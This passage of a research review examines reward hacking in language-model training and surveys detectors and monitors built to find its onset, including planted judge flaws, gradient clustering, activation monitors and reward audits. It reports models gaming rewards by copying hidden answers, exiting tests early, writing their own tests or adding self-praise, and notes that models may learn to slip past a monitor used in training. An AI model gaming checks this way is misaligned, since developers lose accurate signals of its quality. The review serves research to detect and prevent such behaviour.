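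Gao's team found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for the largest possible gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, the data contain too little information to support further improvement. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.26. Increasing the number of comparisons to 100,000 raises the supported K to 7.6 but raises the maximum gain by only 20%, to 3.90.

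The theorem assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed. In tests by Aouad and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the general form of the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The formula gives developers a reason to be suspicious when the proxy keeps rising past the supported K. But it describes a ceiling, so it can't show when quality will start to fall.

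### Code that passes its tests

Developers can use expert judgment as the held-out measure for code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has solved each one. Maintainers of such projects apply a stricter standard because they have to work with the code afterwards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them again.

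The models' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the tests. When METR divided acceptance by the human baseline of 68% to allow for maintainers' inconsistency, the difference shrank to 24 points. Even then, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so their test results were wrong. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults the tests don't measure. An earlier METR comparison used 18 harder tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers, and its results aren't directly comparable.

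A low acceptance rate is evidence of drawdown only if acceptance fell as test scores rose. METR found that both rose, but acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly. That difference is uncertain, and it shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best of their time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, the opposite of what we would expect from drawdown. The models also got only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

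Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project developers often write tests to check one specific change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem, but this sample is too small to rule out a larger error rate. Anyone who sees a gap between test results and expert judgments should therefore check some failures as well as passes.

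### Random audits

Expert reviews are expensive, so a developer with a long list of qualities may be able to check only a few at a time. Suppose the list has 40 qualities, training is drawing down 4 of them, and the developer picks 5 at random. The chance of missing all 4 is

(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × (34 ÷ 38) × (33 ÷ 37) × (32 ÷ 36) = 0.57,

so the chance of checking at least one is 43%. If the developer makes a fresh random choice in each of five rounds, it rises to 1 − 0.57⁵, or about 94%. Not repeating any quality until all 40 have had a turn does better still:

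| Qualities being drawn down | One round | Five independent rounds | Five rounds without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 49% | 63% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 87% |
| 4 | 43% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 69% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

Checking the same 5 qualities every time would leave the chance at 43% no matter how many rounds the developer ran. Random audits are therefore good at detecting broad drawdown but poor at detecting the loss of a single quality. A distortion index could help decide which qualities to check more often, but it might steer the audits away from a loss that nobody predicted.

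These are the chances of testing at least one quality that has declined, but a test can still miss the decline. If each test detects a real decline 60% of the time, the chance of catching at least one falls from 43% to 27% for one round and from 94% to 80% for five. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a decline 5% of the time, 25 tests of a healthy model have a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reducing the error rate to 1% lowers this chance to 22% but requires larger tests. A sensible compromise is to retest a quality with new questions after its first alarm.

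Sampling can also make a single test broader. NAEP gives each pupil only some of its questions, so the full test can cover far more of a subject than one pupil would have time for. A developer could likewise test each checkpoint on a different random sample from a large pool of questions, although this would make comparisons between checkpoints noisier.

### How held-out measures stop working

A held-out measure loses its value if the questions leak into training. Suppose a model can really answer half the questions on a test, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those questions right. It scores 60%, so if its real ability had fallen from 60% to 50%, the leak would hide the decline. Training on similar questions can also inflate the score. In Texas, practising last year's published questions was good preparation for this year's.

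Choosing models by their held-out scores causes a similar problem more slowly. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a standard error of 2 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.7 points too high. Stopping a run when its held-out score falls is a milder form of the same selection. Developers who do either need a second held-out measure that they don't use to make decisions.

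The judge may also share the reward's flaws. If both favour longer answers, for example, padding can raise both scores equally, and comparing them won't reveal the problem, as Tian's team proved. People can check the judge, but they should use answers from the trained model, since the original model may rarely have written answers that exploit the flaw. Researchers can also deliberately add a known bias to a reward and test whether the judge detects it.

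Finally, like stock accounts, held-out tests cover only the qualities someone has listed. *Evaluation Blindness* distinguishes failures that a known check would have caught, had it been run, from failures that no available signal could reveal. A diversity test would have caught the failure in one case it cites, where an AI system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

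Open-ended expert review depends less on such a list. METR's maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, so they could reject it for any reason, and they explained their decisions in their own words. A developer can turn a recurring complaint into a new test. But overall judgements are noisy. If experts accept 68% of a model's work before training and 58% afterwards, a developer would need about 360 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

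## Detecting the onset of reward hacking in training runs

Expert reviews and held-out tests measure a model's quality from outside the training run. Researchers have also built detectors that search the run itself for reward hacking, using the model's answers or its internal calculations. To test whether a detector finds hacking promptly, they need runs in which they know when the hacking began. They rarely know this for ordinary runs, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer, and a model may exploit several flaws in its scorer at once.

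### Planting a flaw in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language model learns from the scores that another, the judge, gives its answers. The researchers add a bonus for a single irrelevant feature:

training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

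where the bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the feature and 0 if not. They record the clean score separately, so it serves the same purpose as the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The four features were stock words and phrases (such as "feel free to ask"), a rigid three-part format, a warm closing, and a final statement praising the answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions.

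The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step where two measures, each averaged over five steps, pass their thresholds. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. Since the bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers try 12 combinations, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%. They use the most common result as the reference onset and report the earliest and latest as a range.

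Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Run | Onset (range), in training steps | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, stock phrases | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, stock phrases | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
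| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

This onset differs from drawdown onset. The paper describes hacking as a rise in the bonus while true quality stays level or falls, but neither threshold uses the clean score. A model that adds "feel free to ask" to an otherwise unchanged answer can therefore pass both without any loss of quality.

The final models show how much the outcomes can differ. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers:

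| Model | HealthBench score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for stock phrases | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for warm closings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The self-praise model ended up worse at health questions than before training. The other two hacking models improved slightly, but less than the model trained without a bonus. Their Arena-Hard scores were almost the same as that model's.

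On VerInstruct, Arena-Hard was misleading. The self-praise model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, above the clean run's 8.5, although its score on a separate instruction-following test had dropped from 31.7 before training to 23.7. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's evaluator gives higher scores to some of the same patterns as the biased judge, in which case this held-out measure shares the reward's flaw.

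### Why the model found some shortcuts sooner

The odds ratios partly explain the wide spread of onsets. They compare how often successful and unsuccessful answers contained the shortcut in the first 60 steps, before any run showed hacking. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut is equally common in both groups.

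Within each set of prompts, shortcuts with higher ratios took hold sooner. When training rewards a good answer, it reinforces everything in that answer, including any shortcut. A shortcut that appears mostly in bad answers gets little of this reinforcement, so the model takes longer to learn that it increases the reward. The pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

None of the ratios is far above 1, however, so the evidence mainly shows that shortcuts associated with failure take longer to become common. It also comes from only six runs, and how common a shortcut is at the start probably matters too. The researchers suggest that rarity explains the two runs without hacking.

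A shortcut that the model finds early can still spread slowly. In most runs, use of the shortcut grew rapidly after onset, but the three-part format spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format's gradual spread is also why its onset has such a wide range.

### Finding the onset in a training log

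The last column of the onset table comes from the researchers' Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for reading samples, counting words and running code. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards from every step, but not the clean scores or any hint about the planted flaw. Because it has the answers, the agent can in principle distinguish two runs with identical scores. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the steps where it spread.

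The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, and one placed an onset 302 steps too early. Two simpler monitors, which judged a few answers at a time from fixed points in the run, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the training reward did not help.

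These results come from dating the onset after the fact. The agent had the whole log, including hundreds of steps in which the shortcut was obvious, so the results don't show whether it would have raised the alarm at step 68 with only the first 68 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues also scored the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, so the false-alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown. The agent also sometimes misidentified the problem. In the HealthBench run with stock phrases, it gave longer answers as the mechanism, though its evidence included the right phrase. Still, at about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough that a developer could use it routinely and check its findings by hand.

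### Gradient fingerprints

When a model copies a hidden answer and then writes plausible reasoning for it, the text may show little sign of the copying. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. A gradient here is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would make a particular answer more likely.

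The GRIFT method calculates this direction for each answer in five of the model's layers, compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and sorts the answers into two clusters. A language model, used in place of a human expert, then reads the 16 most typical answers in each cluster and labels one cluster as hacking. GRIFT scores every other answer by its distance from the two clusters' centres.

The researchers tested it at several checkpoints on three tasks. In mathematics and coding, the prompts contained the correct answer in disguise, for example as a problem ID. To find out whether the model had relied on it, they substituted a wrong answer and checked whether the model then failed. In logic, the model could earn its reward by guessing among a few choices, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer. In mathematics, a model trained with the disguised answers solved only 5.7% of test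 problems by itself, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without them.

GRIFT's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, was around 80% on coding and logic. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 10% on coding and 40% on logic. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer scored about 60% on both. In mathematics, GRIFT already worked at the earliest checkpoints, when most of the hacking was hard to spot in the text.

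The paper reports no separate false-alarm rate, but the contents of the clusters give some indication of it. In coding, about 9% of the answers in the hacking cluster were honest, while more than 40% in the supposedly honest cluster were hacks. In mathematics, the honest share of the hacking cluster fell from 36% at step 5 to 4.5% by step 20, so alarms were least reliable near the onset.

GRIFT's accuracy also dropped once hacks made up more than 90% of answers, because the clustering algorithm favours groups of similar size. A similar problem could arise when every answer is honest, because the algorithm always produces two clusters and the expert then has to recognize that neither contains hacking.

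### Inside the reward model

Early defences compared models with one another. One was to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an exploit would have to work on most of them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* found that such an ensemble reduced one model's sycophancy rate from 68% to 50%, still well above the 34% before reward training. Reward models trained on the same data often share its biases. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed anomaly detection, which compares a system's choices with those of a trusted system and flags unusual differences. Successful training also changes a system's behaviour, so a flagged difference may not be reward hacking.

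The auditing paper instead uses the reward model's internal representations, the numbers that model calculates on the way to a score. One model, the hacker, learns to write answers that earn high rewards and escape detection. A second model, the auditor, learns to tell those answers from ones people preferred. The auditor's examples of hacking are answers that earn more than the preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual way. The researchers then stop training the auditor and use it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers in an ordinary training run.

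At the recommended settings, the auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of good answers and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random good answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the figures must come from different tests. The AUC of 0.82 is probably the safer guide.

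The auditor's performance on exploits it wasn't trained on matters more for detecting losses nobody has listed. An auditor trained on sycophancy recognized padded answers reasonably well, and one trained on padded answers did similarly on sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62.

The researchers also warn that their method may miss failures caused by the preference data. For example, if the people comparing answers consistently preferred confident ones, the auditor would learn to treat unjustified confidence as a sign of quality.

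### Inside the model being trained

Other detectors use the internal activity of the model that writes the answers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data with different shares of reward-hacking examples. For each model, they trained a monitor on the versions fine-tuned with 0% and 100% reward-hacking examples, then tested it on versions with 5% to 90%. The monitor breaks down the activity at each token into simpler features, uses them to estimate the probability of hacking, and averages the estimates over the answer.

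The monitor's F1 scores on the mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. The lowest score came from a mixture with only 5% hacking examples. On the models with no hacking data, the monitor's verdicts matched GPT-4o's completely. But the models learned to hack by imitating written examples, so there was no onset to detect.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) comes closer to a real training run. The researchers built a monitor for a 20-billion-parameter coding model before it had learned to hack. They had another language model write about 1,000 sample solutions, some using one of three known exploits, such as ending the test program before it could check anything. They then ran these solutions through the coding model and trained a small network to recognize the exploits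 from the coding model's internal activity.

The unchanged monitor was then tested on the model after 360 steps of reinforcement learning, when hacking had risen from 0.25% of answers to about half. Among 553 answers, it flagged every hack and 14 answers labelled honest. If about half of the 553 were honest, the false-alarm rate was roughly 5%. Ten of the 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so some of those flags may have been reasonable warnings.

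The result is impressive, but the researchers describe the alarm threshold as exploratory, and those who wrote the instructions for the sample solutions had already read answers from the trained model. The test also compares a model only before and after hacking took hold, so it doesn't locate the onset. A detector can lose its value once developers use it as a training signal, because the model may learn to hack without triggering the alarm.

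A 5% false-alarm rate matters most around the onset, when hacks are rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the threshold for its own internal monitors at that rate. Suppose a monitor with this rate catches every hack and checks 1,000 answers at each step:

| Share of answers that are hacks | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Total alarms |
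|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 98 |

At a hacking rate of 1%, five out of six alarms are false, and the rise from 50 to 60 alarms could easily be chance, since the standard error is about 7. At 5%, the rise is unmistakable. A developer can estimate fairly well when hacking began by counting alarms, even when single alarms are unreliable. But this works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant as training changes the model, which they would have to check by reviewing some of the flagged answers.

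### Forecasting the onset from smaller runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset before a run begins. They define it as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks, which is much later than CHERRL's thresholds. Their models solved programming problems in a setup with one of two loopholes. A model could either write its own test function for the grader to run, or see example tests and write code that merely returned the expected outputs.

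SimHack represents the language model only by its probabilities of producing a correct solution, a hack or anything else on each problem. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts at random and updates the probabilities for those problems. It also updates the probabilities for other problems, because a model rewarded for hacking one problem may start hacking others. It estimates the size of these effects from a few real runs, then repeats the simulation 100 times to produce a range of possible onsets.

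The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast when reward hacking would start under eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts of the typical onset were off by 11.3%, and its ranking of the plans had a 0.85 correlation with the actual ranking. Using five real runs of each plan to predict five others gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot from run to run. But SimHack was only slightly better than this method at forecasting unusually early onsets.

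A model's initial hacking rate was a poor predictor of when onset would occur, since some models that hacked more at first reached it later. Making more attempts per problem and starting with easy problems both tended to make onset earlier. The researchers also used SimHack to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset in real runs by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orders.

This could save a developer many expensive runs, but it works only for a known loophole. An automatic check has to label every attempt in the smaller runs as correct, hacking or other, and the larger run has to draw on the same set of problems. The main results measure only timing errors, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for runs in which hacking never takes over.

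### From planted shortcuts to unlisted losses

For a broader test, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public collections of examples in *RH-Detect*. They asked six ordinary language models to identify the hacks among 5,021 answers from six of these collections. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 and false-alarm rates from 2.2% to 35.3%. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of longer tasks with tools than on the rest.

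The benchmark sorts hacks into six categories, from padding an answer to rewriting the grader. All six describe things a model does to raise its score or hide how it raised it, so the benchmark has no category for a quality that declines because the reward doesn't measure it.

A detector trained on exploits might miss such a loss, because the answers may contain no exploit. The models that Shi and colleagues trained stopped declining unanswerable questions and made ordinary attempts to solve them, without copying a hidden answer or tampering with a test. Lost diversity and falling policy entropy are even harder to find with such a detector, because every answer can be good and the loss becomes apparent only when someone compares many answers to the same prompt.

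The auditing method can discover exploits that nobody listed, since its hacker searches for them. But the hacker looks for answers that earn too much reward, so the method is better suited to finding inflated scores than qualities that have disappeared. CHERRL's agent is more promising because it compares answers from different stages of training. It would still have to decide which of many changes matter, and it focuses on features that have become common in high-scoring answers. The gradual disappearance of a phrase such as "I don't know" could easily look like progress.

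Researchers could test this by adapting CHERRL, replacing the planted bonus with a reward known to erode some quality, as Shi and colleagues did. They could measure that quality at every checkpoint, withhold the results from the detector, and have the detector identify what the model had lost and when. They could also include healthy runs to measure false alarms. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The evidence so far supports using these detectors against known exploits, but it doesn't show that they would detect the slow loss of a quality nobody had thought to list.
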